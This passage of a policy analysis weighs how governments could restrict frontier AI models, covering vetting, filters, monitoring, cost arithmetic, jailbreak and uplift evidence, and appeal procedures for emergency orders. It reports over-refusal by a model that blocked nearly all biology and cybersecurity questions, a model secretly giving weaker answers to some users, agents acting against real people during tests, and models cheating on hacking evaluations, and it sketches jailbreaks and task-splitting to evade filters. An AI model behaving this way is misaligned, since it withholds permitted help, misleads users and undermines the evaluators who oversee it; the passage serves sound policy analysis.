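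Vetting can let in the wrong people, as when unauthorised users got into the Mythos preview on the day Anthropic announced it. It can also exclude legitimate users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the developers now help decide which security firms get the best tools, and so which can compete. This problem remains when officials make the decision instead. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies' eagerness to join the government's "trusted partner" programme and the confusion surrounding it.

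*Asymmetry by Design* recommends choosing users by how securely they can handle a model and how much other people depend on them. In its example of managed access, software suppliers and security companies would get a potentially dangerous model but small businesses would not, so a small clinic would have to rely on a supplier's competence. For the most dangerous models, it proposes that a government or developer keep the model and run realistic test attacks for organisations that ask.

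Anthropic has started to offer something similar. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs, but cannot tell it to write an attack. This is a promising way to reach defenders who would never qualify for direct access. But it depends on customers owning the code they submit, because an attacker who managed to submit someone else's program would receive a list of its weaknesses.

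Daybreak Blue also helps an organisation under attack only if it has already joined. Alex Goller, a security architect at Illumio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the programme closes the gap that left Hugging Face without frontier models. But the July attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when an application might have gone unread until Monday. Any government-required programme should have an emergency route for organisations under attack.

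### Blocked functions

A developer can block particular functions without any information about the user, so it can apply the block to hundreds of millions of people at once. Anthropic lets everyone use its public models to find flaws in their own source code and fix known problems, but its filters may interrupt anyone who analyses malware or checks whether an attack works. This line is hard to draw accurately. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it said that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

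Fable 5 shows how much an imprecise filter can block. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 sent about 8 per cent of tasks to an older model, mostly because they involved science. Vals AI, another tester, found that it refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August adjustment to the biology filters reduced diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent, most noticeably for everyday questions such as how to interpret a lab result. Unless Anthropic accepted more risk, most of the earlier diversions had protected nobody. If a government had written the original settings into an order, users would have had to wait for officials to change them. An order should name the dangerous function and leave the design of the filter to the developer.

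Blocks can also miss dangerous requests, because a jailbreak may disguise a request or an attacker may split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A developer that widens the filter to catch such steps will also reject more requests from honest programmers, as Anthropic did when it blocked the technique Amazon had reported.

Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable also deliberately gave weaker answers to some AI researchers and developers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should tell users when it won't do what they ask. Hiding a block makes it harder for attackers to work around, but honest users may rely on a bad answer and have no reason to appeal. A government should not require or approve hidden blocks unless an independent body can check them.

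### Monitoring

With monitoring, a provider lets people use a function and cuts them off if their behaviour looks dangerous. An account's activity over time can reveal things that a single request does not. A security researcher and a thief may both ask how an attack works, but the thief is more likely to keep asking about systems that belong to other people. OpenAI reviews activity across an account when its filters flag something. During the GPT-5.6 preview, it could also pause an answer while a larger model examined the conversation, and withhold it if necessary.

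Monitoring requires keeping records. Anthropic required customers to let it store their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the change hurt its relations with them. A law firm or clinic that has promised clients that no outsider will keep copies of their data may have to stop using the model, in which case compulsory monitoring affects it much as a ban would.

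Monitoring mostly catches people after they have started. That may be soon enough for a fraudster who needs months, but not for software that can carry out thousands of steps in a weekend. Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Monitoring is therefore a good addition to a block or a vetting programme, but it should not be the only protection against irreversible harm.

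### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom would misuse it for hacking. Officials are considering whether to recall the model entirely, ban its 600,000 foreign users (including 70 of the misusers), or require vetting for the hacking function. Vetting would stop 80 misusers and wrongly refuse 5,000 legitimate users.

| Restriction | Misusers stopped | Misusers left | Legitimate users cut off | Legitimate users cut off per misuser stopped |
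|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recall | 100 | 0 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Ban on foreign users | 70 | 30 | 599,930 | about 8,570 |
| Vetting for one function | 80 | 20 | 5,000 | 62.5 |

Vetting stops more misusers than the ban on foreigners and affects less than 1 per cent as many legitimate users. It also affects each of them less, because they lose only one function of the model. But only 80 of the 5,080 people refused are misusers, so a quick way to correct mistakes is essential.

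The ban does badly because nationality is a weak predictor of misuse. About 1 in 8,570 foreign users is a misuser, compared with about 1 in 13,330 Americans. Although most misusers are foreign, a foreign user is only about 1.6 times as likely as an American to be one. If the developer can't tell who is foreign and has to shut off everyone, the ban becomes a full recall and cuts off 9,999 legitimate users for each misuser stopped.

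A recall would stop the 20 misusers who remain after vetting, but it would also cut off another 994,900 legitimate users, or 49,745 for each additional misuser stopped. If losing the model costs a legitimate user $10 on average, the recall is worthwhile only if the remaining misusers would do an average of at least about $500,000 of damage each. Many ordinary criminals would do less than that. But if even one of the 20 had a realistic chance of shutting down a regional power grid, the recall would be easy to justify.

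If a jailbreak let all but one of the 100 misusers past the vetting, the vetting would cut off 5,000 legitimate users for each misuser stopped. This is fewer than the ban's 8,570, but 99 misusers would remain active. Officials should therefore never choose by this ratio alone. They also need to decide how much remaining danger is acceptable.

If the jailbreak gets all 100 misusers past the vetting, officials have to choose between the ban and the recall. The ban cuts off slightly fewer legitimate users per misuser stopped, as long as foreign misusers obey it. But the people most determined to misuse a model are the most likely to lie about their nationality. If half of the 70 foreign misusers pose as Americans, the ban stops only 35 misusers and cuts off about 17,140 legitimate users for each. A full recall then stops more misusers and cuts off fewer legitimate users for each, at least until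 the developer fixes the jailbreak.

The ranking also changes if the model can cause harm without a malicious user. Suppose the model breaks into another computer system once in every 10 million ordinary tasks, and each user gives it 10 tasks a day. The million users will then unintentionally cause about one break-in a day. Vetting people who ask for help with hacking prevents almost none of these, because the break-ins happen during ordinary work. Banning foreign users removes 60 per cent of the tasks, which still leaves a break-in every two or three days. Only a full recall ends the break-ins that customers cause, but the developer's own tests can still cause others, as OpenAI's did in July. To prevent those, the order would also have to cover the developer's own use, perhaps by allowing tests only on computers without internet access.

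## Setting the evidence that triggers a restriction

Officials choosing between a recall and a filter must decide whether a test result, a report of a jailbreak or news of an attack is enough to act on, without knowing how many of the model's users mean harm. A law can guide them with two thresholds, one for which models it covers and one for what officials must find before they restrict a covered model. Mistakes in the second do more harm, because a developer restricted on poor evidence loses its product, while one covered needlessly only pays for some extra tests.

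### Which models the law covers

Anthropic's June framework covers large developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens just exceeds the threshold. The threshold is hard to dispute, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it.

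Training compute doesn't measure what a model can do. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that the law may then need a threshold based on capability. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses when it runs, which can affect its capabilities. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated the longest hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14, with no change to the models' training.

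Revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies, but a small company can build a capable model. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in July, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, which is about a fifth of the revenue threshold in Anthropic's framework. The framework would therefore cover Z.ai only if the company spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

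Measured capability is the most relevant threshold and the hardest to maintain. AISI found that some of the latest models were at the limit of what its set of short hacking tasks could measure. Setting the threshold also requires deciding how much capability is too much. A safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that developers' own safety frameworks lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the frameworks differ in how often developers test and how large a buffer they leave between an alarming test result and the level they consider dangerous.

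A sensible law would use compute and spending to determine who has to test, because both are easy to check, and use the test results to determine which models officials may restrict. The regulator should also be able to add a cheaper model if tests show that it has the same dangerous ability.

### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A failed safety test | The model can do something dangerous under test conditions | Whether it would work against real targets, and whether safeguards would stop it |
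| A jailbreak | Someone can get past the safeguards | Whether the model then gives help that is dangerous and not available elsewhere |
| Observed misuse | Someone has used the model to try to cause harm | Whether they would have done as well without it |
| An incident | Harm has happened, or nearly happened | Whether the model caused it, and whether a restriction would prevent another |

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone to justify withdrawing a model, not even observed misuse, which may seem the firmest. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some criminals among them, so officials need to know whether the model let those criminals do something they otherwise couldn't.

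Evidence from incidents needs the same care. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software the target relies on. This was serious evidence about the model, but government testers were running it, so the incident supports stricter rules for testing much better than it supports cutting off customers.

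Anthropic's framework would require developers to report four kinds of incident: theft of or malicious tampering with a model's weights, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. These are reasonable grounds for an investigation. However, developers would have 15 days to report, which is too slow for an emergency power, since the whole June order lasted only 18 days.

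### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A developer can usually fix a narrow jailbreak by blocking the technique, so an official who learns of one should normally set a deadline and check that the fix works. Withdrawing the public version makes sense mainly when a universal jailbreak is circulating and the developer can't fix it quickly.

A narrow jailbreak can still be an emergency if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough, such as an unknown flaw in software that half the world's banks use. Anthropic's draft scale, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, allows for this. Assessors set the level by adding up scores on four criteria, including how much help the jailbreak gives and how easy it is to discover. They can then raise the level if it understates the danger, but cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores.

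Anthropic illustrates that last rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A law that uses the scale to trigger a restriction should also set a minimum score for how much the jailbreak helps attackers. The scale adds its scores together, so a well-known jailbreak that helps attackers a little could rank as high as an obscure one that helps them a lot.

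If any jailbreak could justify a restriction, no developer could comply. Limiting the rule to universal jailbreaks would help little, because by December 2025 AISI had found them in every system it had tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Since every company would violate either rule, officials could choose which ones to punish, giving them the unlimited discretion that critics of the June order feared.

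The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is a better measure, because it varies greatly between models. AISI found that the expert time needed to find a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In July the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the models broke for less than $300 each. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

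FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, made up of attacks that some developers' defences already stop. Competitors have met this standard, so a developer's failure to meet it suggests carelessness rather than the limits of the technology. But meeting it doesn't make a model safe, because a criminal gang can easily afford $14,000 and skilled attackers will often need less than FAR.AI estimates.

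### Measuring marginal uplift

To measure marginal uplift, researchers give similar people the same harmful task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon staff, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants with little scientific training wrote plans for fictional attacks. One group had the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third began with the search engine and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

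The experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. An expert-sounding answer is therefore weak evidence of uplift, because people may be able to find much of the same information without the model.

The result also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the help its Beam model gave a novice with the help from a rival model, Kimi K3. This comparison measures only what one more release adds, so it could show no uplift even if both models helped a novice a great deal. A comparison with a search engine would show how much help AI adds.

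Judging a model by the danger it adds to what is already available has a serious weakness when several models become dangerous at about the same time. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous closed models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other already offers. If the regulator accepts both defences, it will restrict neither model, although restricting both would keep the ability away from most attackers. The regulator should therefore compare each model only with what the government cannot withdraw, such as published research, ordinary software tools and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

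Slow growth in risk causes a similar problem. If a rule allows each new model to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), shows how a company might try to prevent this. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model, but only if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would slow the decline in safeguards, but two companies could still keep weakening theirs in response to each other. A regulator can avoid that by comparing total risk with its level in a fixed year, and using today's alternatives only to judge whether a particular restriction would still help.

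A finding in January that a closed model provides uplift could also be out of date by summer, because open-weight models may have caught up by then. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this does not predict how soon open models will match the recent jump in hacking ability.

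### What hacking tests can establish

The best hacking tests can show that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because nobody was guarding the simulated one and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

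Officials also need to know which ability has improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measured how well models exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. It found much less evidence that the ability to find flaws had jumped. Companies using Mythos reported far more flaws, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters because the bypass reported in June was mainly a way of finding them.

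A low score can mean that the testers stopped too early. No model AISI tested could finish the simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A high score can also mislead, since AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Scores also depend on which version of a model is tested. Epoch AI found that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an early version. An official finding should therefore state which version the testers used, how much computing power they gave it, and whether anyone checked how it got its answers.

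### What biology tests can establish

Models now do extremely well on written biology tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, found that an unreleased model outscored every human expert on its written tests, although the model's results on longer tasks were less conclusive. AI also helps novices with biology problems they can solve on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

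Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading AI models without the usual biology filters, and the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, though the AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

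Only nine people finished, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025, and their successors are much more capable. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe, though it is good evidence that written tests can overstate practical help.

Most faster studies leave out laboratory work. Reflection's trial, for example, asked people to plan how to reconstruct a single virus, and nobody checked whether the plans would work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from studies that differ this much. It also recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. A lone amateur may gain a lot of information and still fail in the laboratory, while a small improvement could matter more to a state with specialists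 and equipment. Officials who cite uplift should specify which users would gain.

### Public and classified criteria

Because the tests in Executive Order 14409 are classified, outsiders cannot be sure which models the order covers, but some secrecy is justified. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to do badly on them. A detailed set of hacking tasks might also help attackers or reveal what the government knows about weaknesses in real systems.

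The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details should stay classified but argues the criteria for restricting a model should be public. Otherwise companies can't plan and the public can't judge whether officials acted on evidence. It wants the criteria to state which capabilities prompt a review and how severe a problem must be to count as a national security emergency rather than a bug the developer can fix.

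The Atlantic Council is right, because a government can publish a standard without publishing the test. FAR.AI, for example, has described the kinds of attack a model should withstand but withheld some of its own attacks. Officials could similarly announce that they will review any model that can take over a weakly defended company network unaided, but keep their test network secret. The developer also needs to see the evidence against its own model, if necessary through staff with security clearances, so that it can fix the problem or show that officials are mistaken.

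### A break-even calculation

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flaw in a model's safeguards creates a 1 per cent chance of an incident costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. If suspending the model halves that chance, it reduces the expected loss by $50 million. If the suspension costs users and the developer $5 million a day, it breaks even at ten days.

Now suppose that attackers can get four fifths of the same capability elsewhere. The suspension prevents only a fifth as much harm, so it is worth $10 million and breaks even at two days. In general:

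break-even days = (chance of incident × cost of incident × share of risk removed × share of capability not available elsewhere) ÷ daily cost of the restriction

| Assumptions | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 days |
| Four fifths of the capability is available elsewhere | 2 days |
| The chance of an incident is 0.1 per cent | 1 day |
| The chance of an incident is 10 per cent | 100 days |
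| The chance is 0.1 per cent, but the incident would cost $1 trillion | 100 days |
| A filter removes as much risk for $50,000 a day | 1,000 days |

Nobody can measure the chance of an incident precisely, and reasonable experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. Officials can use the calculation to see which assumption their decision depends on, even though it won't settle the experts' disagreement. For example, if Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the share not available elsewhere was close to zero, so suspending Fable over what that report had demonstrated had almost no value.

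The formula also assumes that the suspension ends the danger, usually because the developer uses the time to fix the flaw. Suppose instead that the model creates a 1 per cent chance of the incident every year it is available, and that nobody fixes anything during the suspension. Halving that risk is worth about $137,000 a day, but the suspension costs $5 million a day, so a suspension of any length would be a mistake. Officials should therefore have to say what they expect to change before access returns.

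### Stronger evidence for broader orders

By the same arithmetic, a broad order needs more evidence because it costs more. An 18-day suspension at $5 million a day costs $90 million, so in the starting case it is worthwhile only if the chance of an incident is at least 1.8 per cent. A filter that removes as much risk over the same period for $50,000 a day is worthwhile if the chance is at least 0.018 per cent. Officials can reasonably require a filter on the basis of one credible report that may be far too weak to justify a suspension.

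The main objection to requiring proof of harm is that it may come too late, since the first confirmed misuse of a model could be an epidemic. The Atlantic Council's proposal has this problem, because it would require officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a public model. That standard would work for a wave of hacking attacks already under way, but it would stop officials from acting on a convincing demonstration of a dangerous capability that nobody had yet exploited. A law should therefore also allow action against imminent harm.

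A 0.1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster can justify a long suspension, but only if someone can explain why the chance is 0.1 per cent and not one in a billion. Before withdrawing a whole model, officials should have to show three things:

- a second team has reproduced the dangerous result
- the model gives more help than tools the government cannot withdraw
- no narrower measure would work in time.

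Officials could order a very short suspension while they carry out these checks. In the starting case, a three-day suspension would cost $15 million, which a 0.3 per cent chance of an incident would justify if the developer could fix the flaw in that time. Officials should have to base any extension on what the checks found, not on the report that prompted them. In June, three days would probably have been enough to try Amazon's examples on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

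## Deciding who decides, and how an order is reviewed and ends

Even a three-day suspension needs an official to sign it and someone outside that official's control to check it. American law already lets agencies that regulate trains and pilots act at once on their own judgement, but they have to defend the decision soon afterwards. A power to restrict access to AI models should work in much the same way, as long as whoever hears the appeal can question the government's technical evidence.

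### Who tests the model

Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA in charge of classified tests. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) help the NSA design the voluntary framework, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI lead, because CAISI tests models under public agreements with developers, while outsiders cannot examine a classified benchmark. CISA would contribute threat data.

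The NSA probably knows more about real attacks than CAISI, which the Atlantic Council admits is underfunded and has no confirmed director. But an intelligence agency may want a model with unusual hacking ability for itself, and that could affect its view of who else should have it. The NSA could help design the hacking tests, while CAISI runs them and is accountable for the results.

Private evaluators are another option. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that developers may shop around for the most lenient one. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases. The system is failing if evaluators who find problems keep losing clients.

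### Who decides and who enforces

Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI made a written finding. Before suspending public access to a model already in use, the government would have to describe the harm in writing and send that finding to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it on new evidence. The proposal borrows from sanctions and foreign investment law, which already require written findings and notices to Congress.

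The committees would have received the finding by June 14. Instead, four House members had to write to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had relied on.

The proposal separates testing from enforcement but does not make the testers independent, because CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department. A Secretary who wants an order can press CAISI for a finding to support it. Dean Ball reports that officials fired a new CAISI head within days of hiring him, which suggests the risk is real. Congress could give the director a fixed term or move CAISI out of the department. Even without those changes, a written finding would help, because a reviewer could compare it with the test results.

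One named official should sign the order. According to the law as published by FindLaw, only the FDA Commissioner can order or cancel a food recall, and the Commissioner cannot delegate that decision. In June, White House and Treasury officials pressed Anthropic, Lutnick signed the letter, and Kessler later told Congress that the analysis was CAISI's job. The division of roles has failed when nobody will say who judged the danger.

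BIS is a reasonable choice to enforce the order, since it already enforces licence requirements. But if the limits bound only BIS, officials could easily avoid them by using whichever other power had the fewest limits. Emil Michael has mentioned the Justice Department as another tool, and the Cato Institute reports that the Federal Trade Commission intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice. The Center for American Progress would therefore require disclosure and court review for any restriction, whatever law officials used to impose it.

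### Notice and reasons

The US Constitution generally requires the government to give notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker when it takes away something valuable. Mark and Scher explain that courts weigh how much the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much extra procedure would burden the government. In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing, as when the Supreme Court let a city seize diseased food. If an AI model posed an imminent danger, the government could probably restrict it before giving the developer a hearing.

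But officials can still explain an order when they act before hearing from the people it affects. *49 USC 44709* requires the FAA to tell pilots and aviation companies its reasons before it suspends their certificates. In an emergency, the FAA must still give its reasons but need not let them respond first. *49 USC 20104*, which covers railways, requires the Secretary of Transportation to describe the unsafe condition in an emergency order and explain how to get relief from the order.

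The June letter said officials were worried about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By Anthropic's account, it did not describe the danger that the company had to fix. An adequate order would identify the version of the model, the dangerous result and the change that would end the restriction, so that the developer would not have to ask what would satisfy the government.

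The Atlantic Council also wants the rules to set a notice period before an order takes effect. A day's notice would let hospitals and security teams prepare, but it could be far too long if a universal jailbreak is spreading. The law could require a day by default and let the official shorten it if they explain in writing why waiting would be dangerous.

### Proposing a narrower remedy

The food recall law gives companies a chance to act first. According to FDA guidance, the agency can order a recall when a company chooses not to conduct one. Under the U.S. Code, officials can also make an order to stop distributing a food apply only in certain areas and markets, if this would not endanger public health. The FDA believes that its power to order recalls has encouraged companies to recall food voluntarily, and Food Safety reports that the agency hardly used this power in the first seven years.

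An AI developer could similarly offer to block one function or limit the model to vetted users. The agency would have a day to accept the offer or explain in writing why it was not enough. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press. If he had been required on 13 June to answer a proposal to exempt those partners, he would have had to say which safeguards were missing.

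Negotiation also lets officials demand unrelated favours. Any agreement should therefore cover only the danger named in the order, and the government should publish its terms. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* describes for Congress how the agency has used its food recall power. An equivalent report on AI should also list the government's requests and any resulting agreements, because officials may get most of what they want without issuing an order.

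### Who hears the appeal

Export orders have long been exempt from the usual judicial review. The National Academies noted that the 1979 export law also had such an exemption, and that no other major export control statute did.

An agency can hear appeals against its own orders quickly, but it has a stake in finding that it was right. A court is more independent but knows less about AI. In aviation, Congress assigned appeals to a board outside the agency that issues the orders.

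Normally, a pilot who appeals an FAA order can keep flying until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides the case. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. It must decide the full appeal within 60 days, after which the case can go to court. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had to file by 14 June and would have had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before Commerce lifted the order.

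| | Railway order | Aviation certificate order | Order to stop distributing food | Order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | Secretary of Transportation | Head of the FAA | FDA | Commerce Secretary |
| First review | Formal agency hearing, on request | Outside board rules on the emergency within 5 days | Informal hearing within 2 days | None |
| Time limit | 30 days if a requested review is unfinished, unless the Secretary renews it in writing | Board must decide the full appeal within 60 days | Set by officials after the hearing | None |

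The aviation review shows how an appeal can exist formally and still be useless. Before April 2000, nobody outside the FAA reviewed its emergency findings on certificates, according to vLex's *Practice and procedures*. Congress added the review after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot, even though independent doctors had found him fit to fly.

AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* found that none of the first 24 petitions had succeeded. Six failed on procedural grounds, such as missing the deadline. In the other 18, the judge had to accept the FAA's factual claims as true and decide only whether they amounted to an emergency. He also interpreted "emergency" to mean serious, not necessarily urgent, so one pilot lost his certificate over violations from about 17 months earlier. An aircraft dispatcher sent the FAA proof of her training, heard nothing for five months and then lost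 her certificate. The judge found this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order.

Such a rule would have required the reviewer to assume that Amazon's bypass was dangerous, so Anthropic could not have argued that it was harmless. A reviewer of AI orders needs security clearance, technical staff and the power to have someone repeat the government's tests on the restricted model and its rivals. The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* says that a typical full hearing lasts one or two days, so a reviewer should be able to examine the main facts within a week. If almost every appeal fails, or companies always settle before a ruling, Congress should ask whether the review is working.

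### When an order lapses

The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit is stricter than the limit for railway orders, because the Secretary of Transportation can extend those without new evidence. Requiring new evidence stops officials from renewing an order out of habit. But it could also end a justified restriction, since there may be nothing new to report if a dangerous flaw is still unfixed. The law should let a fresh test that finds the same danger count as new evidence.

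Thirty days is also too long for a first order, because under that limit the June order would have ended before anyone had to renew it. Officials should have to get a written finding from CAISI before extending an order beyond the few days that the initial checks take.

An order should also end completely, with no reserved right to restore it like the one Lutnick kept in June. Officials should have to make a new finding before issuing a new order. Otherwise, they could let an order expire and issue the same one the next morning.

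The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. This would be a weak safeguard against a president who supports the order, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can overturn one only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An expiry date works better because the restriction ends unless officials justify continuing it, whereas an override leaves it in place until Congress acts.

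### Limits on the agency's own judgement

Two safeguards in Anthropic's framework would limit the agency's discretion. The agency would have to ask a court for any remedy, except perhaps a temporary one in an emergency, and could act only on the four listed violations.

Going to court can be quick. American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so the government could have asked for one on the evening of 12 June. The judge would have had little time to understand the evidence and might have deferred to officials on national security, but the officials would at least have had to explain their reasons to someone outside the executive branch.

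Limiting the agency to listed violations is more troublesome. Suppose government testers find that a model can shut down a power grid, but the developer and the independent evaluator have both reported that it is safe. With no listed violation, the agency can do nothing. Yet it could seek to block the same developer's next model because a risk report was missing. In the power grid case, the agency would be tempted to use its own judgement anyway and hide the real reason, by arguing that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, which are both listed violations.

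The railway law, by contrast, lets the Secretary of Transportation act immediately and face review later if an investigation convinces the Secretary that an unsafe condition is causing an emergency. Congress also worried about officials who do too little, so a railway worker in imminent danger can sue to make the Secretary issue an order if the Secretary had no reasonable basis for refusing. This right to sue would be hard to copy for AI because the likely victims of a model used for hacking may be unknown until the attack. Congress could instead require officials to explain in writing why they did not act when CAISI found a serious danger.

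A good compromise is to let the agency act on its own judgement for only a few days. To continue the order after that, it would need a finding from CAISI, and if the developer appealed, an outside reviewer would have to uphold the order. This would limit the damage from an unjustified order while still letting the agency stop a real danger it had found. Anthropic's framework has room for this arrangement, because Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the independent evaluator's job. If CAISI did that job, its finding of a significant risk of catastrophe would be a listed violation.

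### Retaliation and favouritism

Courts can sometimes stop officials from punishing a company. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that a court blocked the Pentagon's earlier sanctions on Anthropic before they took effect, and argues that the sanctions were plainly retaliation for the company's stand on military use. The motive for the June order was harder to judge. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic.

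A company could argue that singling it out violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Mark and Scher describe *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before it would connect her water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue without proving ill will, because she alleged that the difference was irrational. But Mark and Scher think an AI developer would be very unlikely to win this way, since the government needs only a rational reason for treating companies differently.

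Congress should therefore write equal treatment into the law. Anthropic proposes that no developer should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. To make this enforceable, the agency should run the same test on every comparable model and give the reviewer the results. The reviewer could then check whether a rival's model had failed the same test, and wouldn't need to work out what officials were thinking.

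The Center for American Progress also imagines a president restricting one company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Officials with such interests should have to disclose them and take no part in the decision. Exemptions need the same care as restrictions, because officials could use a list of trusted partners to favour friends, just as they could use an order to punish critics. It would be a bad sign if most orders applied to companies already in conflict with the administration, or if officials kept complaining about a company's attitude instead of its model.

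### Reports that can be used against a developer

The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to a restriction, and recommends that the thresholds for reviewing a model not depend on what companies volunteer. The problem is more serious because, as Stan reports, Michael is responsible for how developers report incidents and has also threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. A developer who finds a jailbreak would have to report it to an official who might use it to justify an order.

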